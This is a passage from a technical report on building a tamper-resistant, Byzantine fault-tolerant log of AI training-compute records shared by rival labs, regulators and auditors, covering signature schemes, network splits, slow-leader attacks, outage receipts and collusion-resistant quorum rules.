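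The setup is awkward for rivals because the shares have to fit together. Dufay and Wattenhofer list two ways to create them. A trusted dealer can generate and distribute all the shares, but a dealer that kept copies could forge certificates. Regulator R2 would have little reason to accept a dealer chosen by R1. The members can also generate the shares jointly, without a dealer, using a complicated protocol.

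Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* that a threshold signature also generally hides which members signed. If the log ever split, the members would have no evidence of who had voted for both entries. That is a serious drawback when the members are rivals, and the threshold signature saves only the space of five ordinary signatures.

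Aggregate signatures are a better fit if the consortium wants short certificates. The widely used BLS scheme adds together signatures that members make with independent keys, so it needs no joint key setup. The combined signature takes 48 to 192 bytes, plus one bit per member to show who signed. But BLS relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

### Quantum-safe certificates

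*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) calls ML-DSA the safest finished quantum-safe standard for signing transactions, but says it does not solve the problem of certificates by itself. Members must either check every signature separately or add another layer of cryptography to compress the signatures.

Kniep and colleagues found no quantum-safe scheme whose certificates stay the same size however many members sign. Among the candidates they compare for about 1,000 signers, the smallest certificate is about 70 kilobytes and takes about half a second to combine and a quarter of a second to check. Another is about 400 kilobytes and takes two to three seconds to combine. A BLS signature is at most 192 bytes and takes about a millisecond to combine. Quantum-safe threshold signatures also exist, but Dufay and Wattenhofer describe them as less mature and less studied than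 ordinary quantum-safe signatures.

Kniep and colleagues avoid the problem with a scheme in which no message contains a list of signatures. Each member sends its vote to everyone, and a member that has seen a quorum of votes then sends everyone a short signed approval. In the seven-member consortium, a member that receives three approvals knows that at least one came from an honest member, so it can safely act as if it had seen the quorum itself. Once it has five, it knows that all the other honest members will also be able to act on the quorum. The number of messages is quadratic in the number of members, but with 1,000 members, each member sends about 1.2 megabytes, compared with 70 megabytes for the scheme with the smallest quantum-safe certificates.

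This solves a problem between members but helps a later inspector less, because a member still has to hand over the individual votes to convince an outsider. The seven-member consortium can keep those votes, since five ML-DSA-65 signatures per entry take 16.5 kilobytes, or 28 megabytes for a run with 1,680 hourly entries.

In November 2026, Dufay and Wattenhofer reduced the number of bits that protocols with ordinary signatures need when message delays have a known limit and almost half the members may be faulty. The number used to grow with $n^3$ and now grows with about $n^{2.3}$. One of their ideas is to use accusations in place of missing votes. If R1 signs an accusation against A, at least one of the two must be faulty, since honest members accuse only members they know to be faulty. The others can then leave both out and require fewer votes from those who remain.

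The consortium would gain little from this protocol. It relies on messages arriving within a known time, which is risky when an attacker may be able to delay them. The amount of data it sends also grows faster with signature length, roughly as the length to the power 1.3. Ignoring constant factors, a cubic protocol with 100 members sends almost four times as much data as this one with 64-byte signatures, but only slightly more with ML-DSA-65.

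### The lattice findings of late 2026

ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It uses lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep signatures reasonably short. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's research on these structured lattices became a public concern for anyone planning to rely on them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes a new quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. If the number of structured components stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows as $d^{O(\log d)}$, where $d$ is the size of each component. This is much slower than cryptographers had expected.

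The algorithm does not break ML-DSA. CIRG estimates that using it to attack even the weakest version would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The algorithm's advantage appears as $d$ grows, but ML-DSA keeps $d$ at 256 and gains strength by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry was more likely to cause harm.

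On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its quantum-safe standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that, a day earlier, US security agencies had disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Keeping ordinary signatures until the lattice question is settled is therefore not safe either.

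CIRG expects the lattice attack to improve. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that can replace a scheme quickly. The consortium can follow all three recommendations. Seven members would exchange about 400 kilobytes per batch if they signed with both Ed25519 and the strongest version of ML-DSA, whose signatures take 4,627 bytes.

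They could also add SLH-DSA, a signature standard that relies only on hash functions, which the log needs anyway. Its compact version produces 7.9-kilobyte signatures. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* measured 3.58 transactions a second with it, or about 0.28 seconds each. That would be far too slow for a busy payment system, but three signatures in succession would delay a training-log entry by less than a second.

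Old entries need protection as well. Someone who breaks the signature scheme in 2040 could forge five votes for a false entry dated 2027. But if the members have by then signed the log's latest hash with a newer scheme, the false entry won't match the hash chain leading up to that hash.

### What tests of real systems found

According to Yin and colleagues, early Byzantine protocols were usually designed for four or seven members on a local network. The consortium is close to that original use, except that its members are farther apart.

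Yin and colleagues compared HotStuff with BFT-SMaRt, an established system based on PBFT, on Amazon servers less than a millisecond apart. With four servers, HotStuff handled more requests per second at a similar delay, although BFT-SMaRt used faster message authentication codes and one fewer round of votes. Batching helped HotStuff by spreading the computation for each signature over many requests. Above 400 requests per batch, waiting for the batch to fill took more time than batching saved on signatures.

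Yin and colleagues then increased the number of servers to more than 100. HotStuff's throughput stayed higher than BFT-SMaRt's and its delay stayed comparable, but it scaled better only up to about 32 servers. They attribute this limit to their prototype's certificates, which were plain lists of signatures, so the test did not show what threshold signatures would achieve. HotStuff also outperformed BFT-SMaRt when they added delays of 5 and 10 milliseconds between servers.

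One test counted the signatures and message authentication codes that BFT-SMaRt had to check during leader changes. The number of codes grew with the cube of the number of servers, and the number of signatures grew with the square. HotStuff needed no extra checks. BFT-SMaRt got stuck when leader changes were forced often, so the time the two systems took to change leaders could not be compared.

These tests cover much shorter distances than the consortium's. A message across the Pacific takes about ten times as long as the largest artificial delay, and at that distance the number of steps matters more than the number of messages. Kniep and colleagues simulated a larger and more widely spread group, the roughly 750 computers that ran the Solana blockchain in April 2026. Half of them had a final result within 130 milliseconds when certificates used BLS, and within 140 milliseconds when the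 members exchanged quantum-safe approvals instead. The simulation used real average delays between locations, but it is weaker evidence than a running system.

### Where the cost starts to matter

The table shows the limits for members that use ML-DSA-65 signatures and make a checkpoint after every batch. The second column assumes that each member can use 10 megabits per second for votes and checkpoints. The last two columns show how long a new leader with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take to send its first message to everyone, using the 1999 version of PBFT or HotStuff with plain lists of signatures.

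| Members | PBFT batches per second | New PBFT leader | New HotStuff leader |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 20 | 0.1 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| 31 | 4 | 7 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 | 1.2 | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 65 hours | 3 minutes |

Ordinary voting would be practical even with 1,000 members, who could still handle seven batches a minute. PBFT's leader change starts to take more than a minute at about 60 members, or could at about 15 if they kept the interval of 128 positions between checkpoints. A pause of a few minutes would do little harm to a log with hourly entries, but several faulty leaders in a row would make the pause much longer. A consortium of more than a few dozen members should therefore use the leader change from HotStuff or a similar protocol, even if it never uses threshold signatures.

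More organisations can take part if only some of them vote. Lewis-Pye mentions the standard method, in which a small committee runs the protocol and sends the result to everyone else, who adopt the majority answer. If seven members voted and each sent the result to the other 93, a batch would take 735 messages, compared with 19,800 if all 100 voted. But the log could then tolerate only two faulty committee members, even if the other 93 members were all honest.

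In the seven-member consortium, three labs that each sent a root every minute would need at most three batches a minute. The members could handle about 400 times as many within the 10-megabit allowance. They would reach that limit only if they voted on raw measurements one by one. A single large run, producing about 100 records a second, would then exceed it.

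## What happens when links fail or messages are delayed

If links between the seven members fail, the log may stop accepting entries, but honest members' copies will not conflict as long as at most two members are faulty. Designers have to favour one property, here safety over liveness, because no protocol can guarantee both when messages may take any length of time. Training continues while the log is down, so the consortium also needs a rule for the records that labs produce in the meantime.

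### Why no protocol can guarantee a decision

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if message delays have no limit and even one member might crash, no deterministic protocol (one in which members never make random choices) can guarantee a decision. This holds even if nobody lies, every message eventually arrives, and only one member has to decide. Members in this model have no clocks to time one another with, so they cannot tell a crashed member from a slow one.

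Suppose the members must choose between A's entry for hour 300 and a null entry. The proof shows how unlucky timing can keep them undecided forever:

1. At least one starting position is undecided, meaning that either outcome is still possible. To see why, take a start that leads to the null entry and one that leads to A's entry, and turn one into the other by changing one member's preference at a time. If every start along the way had a fixed outcome, two neighbouring starts would have different outcomes. Say they differ only in U1's preference. If U1 crashes before sending anything, the other six see no difference between the two starts and must reach the same outcome from both, which is a contradiction.
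2. Now suppose the members are undecided and a message is waiting for R1. There is always some order of events in which R1 receives that message and the outcome stays open. If there were not, the outcome would at some point depend on whether R1 received the message just before or just after one other step. If another member took that step, the order would make no difference to where everyone ended up. If R1 took it, only R1 would know the order, and R1 might fall silent. The others would have to decide without R1, and their choice would be wrong for one of the two orders.
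3. Repeat this with the oldest waiting message each time. Every message arrives, but the members never decide.

Nobody crashes in the resulting sequence of events. The members fail to decide only because they have to allow for a crash.

Such perfectly bad timing is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker who controls the delays could try to produce it. Fischer and colleagues pointed to two ways around the result. Designers can make more realistic assumptions about timing, as PBFT does, or they can let members use random numbers and accept a decision with probability 1 rather than in every possible run.

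PBFT uses timers to decide when to replace a leader, not to decide whether an entry is valid. If the timers are too short, members waste time replacing honest leaders, but they still need five votes to accept anything. To guarantee progress, Castro and Liskov assume that message delays do not grow faster than the timers indefinitely. They expect this to hold in any real system whose operators eventually repair network faults.

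### Splits of four against three and five against two

Suppose a dispute or a damaged cable leaves A, B, R1 and U1 in contact with one another but not with C, R2 and U2. The log halts, because an entry needs five votes and the two sides have only four and three members. Neither side can replace the leader, because that also takes five members.

If U1 accepted an entry just before the links failed but the rest of its side had not, PBFT's second round of votes ensures that the others accept the same entry once the links return.

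Two dishonest members with private links to both sides could not fork the log either. If A and B secretly voted with C, R2 and U2, that side would have the five votes needed to accept entries. But R1 and U1 would have at most four votes, even counting those of A and B, so they could not accept a conflicting entry.

One member that can reach both sides is enough to reconnect them, since it can forward the others' signed messages but cannot alter them. A modest satellite link could carry the votes.

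*Cassandra* (2026) describes a protocol that lets each side of a network split do some useful work. It has separate certificates for provisional and final progress, so isolated groups can order entries provisionally and reconcile them when the network recovers. The consortium can get much of this benefit more simply if each lab keeps its own hash chain.

If only C and R2 lose contact with the other five parties, the log keeps running, because those five can still form a quorum. They can also replace C if it was the leader. But the quorum needs all five votes, so the log stops if U2's server also crashes.

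*Vantage* (2026) reports a similar test of a different protocol, in which three of ten members crashed. The other seven kept handling 1,000 transactions a second. Their median delay was about 0.46 seconds before the crash, rose to nearly 1.4 seconds shortly after the three restarted, and then returned to its earlier level.

C and R2 have little to copy when they reconnect. In a week, A and B would have added 336 hourly entries, or less than 6 megabytes with quantum-safe certificates. For comparison, *Chimera* (2026) reports that a server with 5 gigabytes of log entries, rejoining a local network under one of the schemes compared, took about 6 seconds to load the log from disk and 18 seconds to synchronise. C and R2 may have to wait longer to vote than the copying takes. Under PBFT, a member that has asked for a new leader stops taking part under the old one, so C and R2 might not vote again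 until the next change of leader.

### Timers that double

PBFT's doubling timers start only after five members have asked for a new leader. The first new leader has time $T$ to get an entry accepted, the next has $2T$, then $4T$, and so on.

Suppose $T$ is 10 seconds, but congestion makes every message take a minute. A new leader's first message and two rounds of votes then take three minutes. The timers of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds all run out, but the next one lasts 320 seconds, which is enough if that leader is honest. If the network splits into groups of four and three, the timers do not keep doubling, because neither group can collect the five requests needed to start the next timer.

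In *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols*, Miller, Xia and colleagues showed how an attacker who controls the network could exploit these timers. Once one member has crashed, the attacker delays messages whenever an honest member is due to lead and delivers them promptly when it is the crashed member's turn. The periods of prompt delivery grow longer and longer, but the crashed leader cannot use them. When the researchers tried this on a small implementation of PBFT, the members kept requesting leader changes that never succeeded.

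The attacker has to make each delay longer than the last, which violates PBFT's timing assumption. A temporary version of the attack does not violate it but can still cause a long stoppage. If the network recovers just as the crashed member's turn begins, the others may have to wait for a timer twice as long as the disruption, so a four-hour disruption could lead to another eight hours of waiting. The consortium could avoid this by capping the timer at, say, ten minutes. It would lose the formal guarantee of progress when messages are slower than that, but seven organisations with hourly reports could raise the cap by hand.

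### A leader that is just fast enough

A dishonest leader can slow the log without controlling the network. *Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) describes a leader that does this by staying just within the time limit. PBFT members time only the first entry in their queues, so B can remain leader by proposing the first entry in each of three honest members' queues just before their timers run out. The remaining honest members are too few to replace B.

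If those three queues are identical, B needs to add only one entry per timeout, or six an hour with a ten-minute timer. The log could keep up with hourly reports from three labs, but if each lab reported every minute, it would fall behind by 174 entries an hour. Timing every waiting entry would not solve the problem, because an honest leader would look slow whenever many entries arrived at once.

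An attacker can also lengthen the timers beforehand by flooding the network until several honest leaders have failed, then stopping when a dishonest one takes over. According to Amir and colleagues, PBFT has no procedure for shortening the timers again.

The designers of the Prime protocol tested the slow-leader attack on seven servers with 50-millisecond delays between them. Without an attack, PBFT handled almost 850 updates a second. Under attack, it handled fewer than 30 with a 300-millisecond timer and 2 with the default five-second timer. Prime handled about 400 under attack.

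In Prime, members exchange entries and confirm receipt before the leader puts them in order. The leader only sends regular summaries of those confirmations, which takes the same effort however many entries are waiting. Members measure the delays on their links, work out how soon an honest leader should respond, and replace a leader that takes longer.

*Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) takes a different approach with Aardvark, a modified version of PBFT. Members expect each leader to process at least 90% as many requests per second as the best recent leader. After five seconds, they start raising this target by 1% at every checkpoint and replace the leader when it falls short, so they eventually replace even an honest leader. The table shows requests per second when the leader delayed its proposals.

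| Delay added by the leader | PBFT | Aardvark |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61,710 | 38,667 |
| 1 millisecond | 5,041 | 38,542 |
| 10 milliseconds | 4,853 | 37,340 |
| 100 milliseconds | 1,097 | 37,903 |

Aardvark is slower when everyone follows the protocol, mainly because it requires signed requests, which the consortium needs anyway. Clement and colleagues also tested a leader that held back one client's requests. Under PBFT, that client completed 1.25 requests a second, while the other clients averaged 1,446. Under Aardvark, whose members also check whether the leader is favouring some clients, it completed 358 and the others averaged 465.

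A log with three entries an hour has too little traffic for Aardvark's throughput target to be very useful, so Prime's measure of response time would suit it better. If the members also changed leaders after every batch, one slow leader could delay only one batch in seven.

### Random numbers in place of timers

HoneyBadgerBFT, the protocol that Miller and colleagues proposed, has no leader and no timers. With seven members, it adds a batch of entries as follows:

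1. Each member picks some waiting entries at random, encrypts them with a shared public key and broadcasts them. Two rounds of confirmation ensure that if one honest member accepts a proposal, all of them eventually do.
2. The members hold a yes-or-no vote on each of the seven proposals. A member votes yes for each proposal it has received. Once five votes have ended in yes, it votes no on any others that it hasn't yet voted on.
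3. If the members disagree in one of these votes, they use their key shares to produce a random bit that nobody could have predicted, and vote again with its help. Each extra round makes continued disagreement less likely.
4. The members combine their key shares to decrypt the chosen proposals, then sort the entries and add them to the log.

The random bit gets around the result of Fischer and colleagues because an attacker who wants to keep the members undecided has to choose which messages to delay without knowing the bit, and eventually guesses wrong. The encryption prevents censorship because nobody knows whose entries a proposal contains until the members have chosen it.

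The broadcasts alone take 630 messages per batch, compared with 84 for a whole PBFT vote. That is still little traffic for an hourly log. The shared keys are a bigger drawback, because they are as awkward to set up as those for threshold signatures, and the known ways to do that without a dealer rely on timing. The protocol is also harder to get right. *Formal Verification of Blockchain Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) gives a four-member example in which one liar can prevent the yes-or-no vote from ever ending.

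*Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols* (Bhujel, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared HotStuff with FIN, a newer protocol without leaders or timers. With 31 members and no added delay, HotStuff took 0.56 seconds and FIN took 3.20 seconds. When an attacker delayed the current leader's messages by 400 milliseconds, HotStuff took 9.90 seconds and FIN still took about three seconds. HotStuff's timers were off in these tests, so members could not vote out a slow leader. With ten members and no attack, both protocols finished within about 70 milliseconds.

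HoneyBadgerBFT doesn't help in a split of four against three, because it also needs five members. A government that controls a cross-border cable could stall PBFT by selectively delaying messages. HoneyBadgerBFT would withstand that attack, but the government could cut the cable instead. For hourly reports, PBFT with capped timers and regular changes of leader is probably good enough.

### Training continues when the log stops

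The consortium could require labs to pause training whenever the log is down. But three silent members could then stop every run, and a one-day halt would waste about 393,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 16,384 chips. It makes more sense for the labs to keep training and submit their records later:

1. At the end of each hour, the lab makes a batch root as usual, links it to its previous one and signs it.
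2. It sends the root to every member it can reach. Each of them replies with a receipt, a signed statement of the root and the time it arrived.
3. When the links return, the lab submits the missing roots in order, along with the receipts. The members who issued the receipts also submit the roots they hold.
4. The members check that the chain continues from the lab's last accepted entry. They add the roots at the next free positions, so the log shows both the hour that each root covers and when it got in.

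Without receipts, a lab could still rewrite a chain that nobody else has seen. If C has no outside contact for 72 hours, it can change the first hour's records at any point before it reconnects.

Receipts from two other members prevent this. The consortium allows for two faulty members, so if C is cheating, at most one other member is helping it. At least one of the two receipts is therefore honest, and the later of their two dates counts. If C collected receipts for two versions of the same hour, hoping to choose between them later, the honest members would submit both roots, and C's signatures on them would expose it.

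| Lab's position | Other members it can reach | How long it can change an hour's records |
|---|---:|---|
| All links work | 6 | About an hour |
| In a group of five | 4 | About an hour |
| In a group of four | 3 | About an hour, if it collects receipts |
| In a group of three | 2 | About an hour, if it collects receipts |
| In a group of two | 1 | Until the links return |
| Alone | 0 | Until the links return |

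A split that stops the whole log can allow less backdating than one that isolates C and R2 while the other members continue. R2's receipts are still useful, but the other members cannot rule out that R2 is helping C.

Inspectors should sample unconfirmed hours, those without two receipts, separately from the rest of the run. Suppose C falsifies the records for ten of its 72 unconfirmed hours, and inspectors always recognise a false record when they check it. Checking 20 random hours from the whole 1,680-hour run would catch C only about 11% of the time, but checking 20 random hours from the 72 unconfirmed ones would catch it about 97% of the time. C would also have to make its false records fit the checkpoints before and after the gap.

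### Outage or refusal

When C's report is missing, the other members cannot tell whether an outage blocked it or C refused to send it, even after a deadline passes. A deadline rule should therefore depend on what arrived and when, not on why a report is late.

Suppose each root is due ten minutes after the hour. It counts as on time if the lab has two receipts dated before the deadline, even if the log accepts it much later. Without this rule, a slow leader could make a rival's report late. A lab whose run has paused must still send a root showing zero GPU-hours, so a training crash doesn't excuse a missing root.

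If no root arrives, five members can sign statements that they have not received it and add them to the log as a gap entry. At least three of the five are honest, so two liars cannot create a gap if C's root reached all the honest members in time. A gap entry does not mean C did anything wrong. C can fill the gap later, but the hour stays unconfirmed unless C produces two receipts from before the deadline.

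More inspection would be a better response to gaps than automatic fines or no consequences. C's rivals could trigger automatic fines by flooding its connection, and if gaps had no consequences, C could fake an outage whenever it wanted time to rewrite its records. After 48 unconfirmed hours in one run, for example, inspectors could visit C's data centre, collect the missing roots in person and re-run some of the work from those hours. This would take some of the lab's time even if it were honest, but a dishonest lab would risk being exposed.

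Long gaps should be rare if labs have other ways to send a root. A 256-bit hash is 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough to read to two auditors over the phone. A damaged cable could explain a few missing reports, but it would not easily explain a lab's failure to get a single hash to anyone for two days.

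## When the members are rivals and may collude

PBFT protects the seven-member consortium against any two faulty members, even if they collude. It does not protect against three, and some groups of three could plausibly collude, such as labs A and B and the regulator with authority over both. If the members can identify which groups might act together, they can base the voting rule on those groups instead of on a maximum number of faulty members. But this works only if the consortium contains at least four parties that are independent of one another, however many seats it has.

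### Why failures may not be independent

Castro and Liskov assume that servers fail independently. To keep failures independent when there are attackers, they say each server should run different software and have its own administrator and password. Their proof doesn't depend on independence, because it allows a single attacker to control all the faulty servers. The assumption matters because independent failures make it plausible that no more than $f$ servers are faulty.

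If each of the seven members is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more are faulty at once about 0.003% of the time. If A, B and R1 are always faulty together, that happens about 1% of the time, or about 300 times as often.

The three labs compete, but they share some interests. Under a limit on training compute, all three might want the log to be down when inspectors want to draw a sample. They could also halt it without conspiring. If each lab independently stopped voting in protest at a new rule, the remaining four members would be one vote short of a quorum.

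R1's authority over A and B is a more direct link. R1's government could order both labs to hand over their signing keys and forbid them to tell anyone. R1 might also want its own country's labs to win, and so help them cheat. C and R2 have the same kind of relationship.

If the members all run the same software, an attacker who steals the key for signing its updates could take over seven servers at once. Shamis and colleagues point out that extra servers don't help if the same members run them, and that independent members are hard to find. The association behind the cryptocurrency Diem had only 26 members, and other consortia are smaller.

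### Listing the groups that might act together

An adversary structure is a list of the sets of members that might be faulty at the same time. When message delays have no known limit, members can reach agreement only if no three sets on the list together include every member. The rule $n > 3f$ is the special case in which the list contains every set of $f$ members.

*Multivalued Consensus* (Mizrahi and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives an argument about a simpler protocol that also shows why this condition prevents conflicts in a vote. Suppose R2 accepts 4,000 GPU-hours after hearing from everyone except some set on the list, and U1 accepts 9,000 after hearing from everyone except another set on the list. The faulty members form a third set. If the three sets don't cover everyone, at least one honest member is outside all of them and voted for both figures, which honest members never do. So R2 and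 U1 cannot both have accepted.

If three sets together include every member, each set can take the place of one of the three parties in the proof of the one-third limit, so agreement is impossible. The table applies this condition to the consortium.

| Sets that might be faulty together | Do any three cover all seven? |
|---|---|
| {A, B, R1}, {C, R2}, {U1, U2} | Yes, so agreement is impossible |
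| {A, B, R1}, {C, R2}, {U1}, {U2} | No |
| {A, B, R1}, {C, R2}, {U1}, {U2}, {A, B, C} | No |

In the last row, covering the two auditors takes two sets, and no remaining set contains the other five members. The consortium can therefore withstand a conspiracy of all three labs, or of A, B and R1, as long as U1 and U2 are never faulty together. Both coalitions exceed the limit of $f=2$.

The members can no longer just count to five. They accept an entry once they have votes from everyone outside one of the listed sets:

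| Set that might be faulty | Votes that are enough without it |
|---|---|
| A, B, R1 | C, R2, U1, U2 |
| C, R2 | A, B, R1, U1, U2 |
| A, B, C | R1, R2, U1, U2 |
| U1 | A, B, C, R1, R2, U2 |
| U2 | A, B, C, R1, R2, U1 |

Suppose A, B and R1 sign two versions of hour 300. C and U1 see only the first and vote for it, while R2 and U2 see only the second and vote for that. Under the ordinary rule both versions have five votes and the log splits. Under the new rule neither passes, because each lacks the votes of an auditor and one other member.

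### The price of trusting the auditors

The new rule protects against some coalitions of three but, unlike the five-vote rule, not against every pair. If U1 and U2 did collude, they could split the log by themselves by voting for one version with C and R2 and for another with A, B and R1. Both groups would have enough votes.

The log also stops whenever an auditor and any other member are offline together. If each server is independently down 1% of the time, this rule stops the log for about two and a half hours of a 1,680-hour run, compared with three minutes under the five-vote rule.

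Other parts of the protocol that count members also have to change. During an outage, lab A was supposed to collect receipts from two other members. Receipts from B and R1 prove nothing if A, B and R1 are colluding. But one receipt from U1 would be enough, since no entry on the list has A and U1 faulty at the same time.

If the auditors are independent of each other and of everyone else, the condition would hold even if the list included every group of four among the labs and regulators. But if U1 relies on lab A for its income or its access, the list has to include {A, B, R1, U1}. That set, {C, R2} and {U2} together cover everyone, so the condition fails. The safety of the log therefore depends on the auditors' finances as well as their servers.

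Shared software could also undo the auditors' independence. If U1 and U2 ran the same program, one bug could affect both, which would put {U1, U2} back on the list. The consortium could avoid this by using four implementations: one for A, B and R1, one for C and R2, and one for each auditor. A bug in any of them would affect only members who are already together on the list.

Larger groups can plan for several kinds of shared failure at once. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (Alpos and Cachin, 2020) mentions an example in which members differ by location and operating system. With four locations, four systems and one member for each combination, the 16 members can withstand the loss of a whole location and a whole operating system at the same time. That makes seven faulty members, compared with an ordinary fault limit of five for a group of 16. Any three of these combined failures leave at least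 one member untouched.

### Independent blocs count, not seats

If each member belongs to exactly one bloc and any one bloc might be wholly dishonest, a consortium needs at least four blocs to meet the condition.

A log between two states has only two blocs if each government can direct everyone on its own side, and adding ten American labs and ten Chinese auditors would not change that. Adding one neutral organisation makes three blocs, which is still too few. The two states need at least two outsiders that are independent of both governments and of each other. The seven-member consortium just meets this requirement if A, B and R1 are American, C and R2 are Chinese, and the two auditors, U1 and U2, are neutral. If U1 were American and U2 Chinese, the consortium would have only two blocs.

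*Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025) considers a related case in which the parties form two sides, each with its own fault limit. If fewer than a third of one side can be faulty, no three possible sets of faulty parties cover everyone, however many are faulty on the other side. A panel of four neutral auditors, at most one of them dishonest, could therefore protect the log's integrity even if every lab and both regulators conspired. The auditors would then provide all the security, and the labs' and regulators' votes would add little.

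Two states could also run the log without outsiders by requiring both to sign every entry. Neither could then add an entry without the other's agreement. But either could stop the log by refusing to sign, a failure that Byzantine agreement is meant to prevent.

Finding two outsiders that both governments consider independent may be harder than solving any of the computer science problems. R2, for example, might well regard Britain's AI Security Institute as part of the American bloc.

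### When members cannot agree on the list

One response is to let each member keep its own list, an approach called asymmetric trust. The Stellar and XRP Ledger payment networks use forms of it. It seems well suited here because the American and Chinese members will have different suspicions.

Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry all the way down*, found that letting members keep separate trust lists doesn't make agreement possible in any additional case. Whenever enough trust remains for agreement, a common list built from the separate ones would also have worked. Separate lists can be compatible with more patterns of failure than a common list, but in those extra cases members can carry out only simpler tasks, such as a broadcast that some honest members may never receive.

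Suppose A, B and R1 in the consortium allow for either {C, R2} or {U1, U2} being faulty. The other four allow for {A, B, R1}, or for one auditor at a time. These lists pass the compatibility test for asymmetric trust. Now suppose both auditors, U1 and U2, are dishonest. A allowed for this, so it has a quorum of honest members in A, B, C, R1 and R2. But C and R2 did not allow for it, and every quorum they accept includes a dishonest auditor. A's quorum therefore includes two honest members, C and R2, whose decisions A cannot rely on. Amores-Sesar and colleagues measure this as the depth of a member's trust. Agreement needs a depth of at least two, and A has a depth of one.

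So the members have to negotiate a common list, or at least publish their own lists and work out a common one. This may be uncomfortable, since R1 would have to state in writing that it thinks R2 could conspire with C.

### Whether complicated lists cost more messages

Every time a vote arrives, a protocol has to check whether the set of votes is large enough, so a complicated rule could slow it down. Alpos and Cachin put such rules into HotStuff. They wrote the rule as a formula, because one of their examples had 792 different quorums for 16 members. They saw no significant slowdown in tests with up to 40 servers. A second method, which encodes the rule as a matrix, was noticeably slower.

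The adversary structure can also raise the minimum amount of data that members must exchange. If $n$ members must all learn an entry of $L$ bits, they need to receive roughly $nL$ bits in total. With an ordinary fault limit, protocols come close to this when entries are long. In August 2026 Mizrahi and Wattenhofer proved that some adversary structures that satisfy the three-set condition raise the requirement to about $n^{4/3}L$, an increase by a factor of about $n^{1/3}$.

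This is because members who missed an entry need others to send it to them. With an ordinary limit, any quorum contains many honest members, so each can send a small fragment. But an awkward list might leave a quorum with only a few members who are certain to be honest, so each has to send much more.

This result has several conditions:

- The structures are special ones that Mizrahi and Wattenhofer built from finite geometry. The smallest in the family that meets the three-set condition has 30 members.
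- The entries have to be long.
- If message delays have a known limit, the result applies only to protocols with no chance of error. Members who compare hashes avoid the extra cost, in return for a negligible chance of a mistake.
- If delays have no known limit, the result holds even with cryptography, but only for protocols in which members stop sending messages once they have a result.

The seven-member consortium logs entries of about 250 bytes, and its members stay online, so any member that missed an entry can ask for it. The consortium therefore has no reason to expect more message traffic.

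### Members who follow their interests

So far, this report has treated every member as either honest or capable of anything. A lab more likely falls between the two, following the protocol unless it would gain more by cheating. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposed a model of this behaviour for services that span several organisations. The model includes Byzantine members, who may do anything; altruistic members, who follow the rules regardless; and rational members, who deviate when they benefit.

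The model suits the consortium in one respect, because a protocol can be designed so that selfish members have no reason to break it. But *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (2012) points out that this line of work assumes rational members deviate only if they would gain no matter what the Byzantine members do, and that it does not consider collusion among rational members. A lab might well risk a deviation that would benefit it only sometimes, and collusion between A and B is one of the main dangers here.

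Later models do allow collusion. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) lets rational members work with Byzantine ones and groups the rational members by which outcome benefits them, such as a fork. In the consortium, a lab that had misreported its compute might want a fork so it could dispute the record, while a lab about to be inspected might prefer the log to stop.

Cryptocurrency researchers have tried to buy off such coalitions. In STAKE, which Naderi and Gramoli (2026) describe in *STAKE*, every member pays a deposit. The protocol then gives conspirators a reason to betray one another:

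1. The members vote as usual. A conspirator who wants to defect pretends to go along and collects the conflicting messages that the others sign.
2. Everyone sends out an encrypted message, containing either the result of the vote or proof of the fraud. Nobody can yet tell which.
3. The members reveal the contents before the decision becomes final. Those who signed conflicting messages lose their deposits, and the protocol uses the money to reward the defectors.

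With large enough deposits, this works even if only slightly more than a third of the members are honest. A consortium of seven could have four potential conspirators, and by Naderi and Gramoli's formula, one defector among them would be enough to warn everyone.

Fines alone may not work. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026) show in *SNARE* that once a coalition is large enough to split the log, a protocol also has to reward members for exposing the coalition. They also suggest a defence that needs no deposits. An extra round of votes with a quorum of about four-fifths prevents up to about 60% of the members from splitting the log, whatever their motives. Like raising the consortium's quorum from five to six, this makes the log harder to split but more likely to stop.

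Deposits make sense for payments because the most a thief can steal is a known sum, but nobody can say what it would be worth to a lab or a government to hide a training run that put it ahead of its rivals. An agreement could still reward defection by promising lenient treatment to the first member that handed over proof of a conspiracy, as competition authorities do with cartels. Even if nobody ever used the offer, each conspirator would have to consider that another might.

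### Blocking a rival's entries

Colluding members can do harm without signing anything false. Suppose A, B and R1 want to keep C's report for hour 300 out of the log. When one of them is leader, it leaves the entry out. When an honest member leads and proposes the entry, the three don't vote, so it gets only four votes, too few to pass. PBFT accepts entries in order, so nothing after it can get in either. The other four members must either leave out C's entry or let the log stop.

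Two members couldn't do this under the five-vote rule, because the other five would outvote them. The rule based on the list of sets protects C against all three, since C, R2, U1 and U2 can accept the entry without them.

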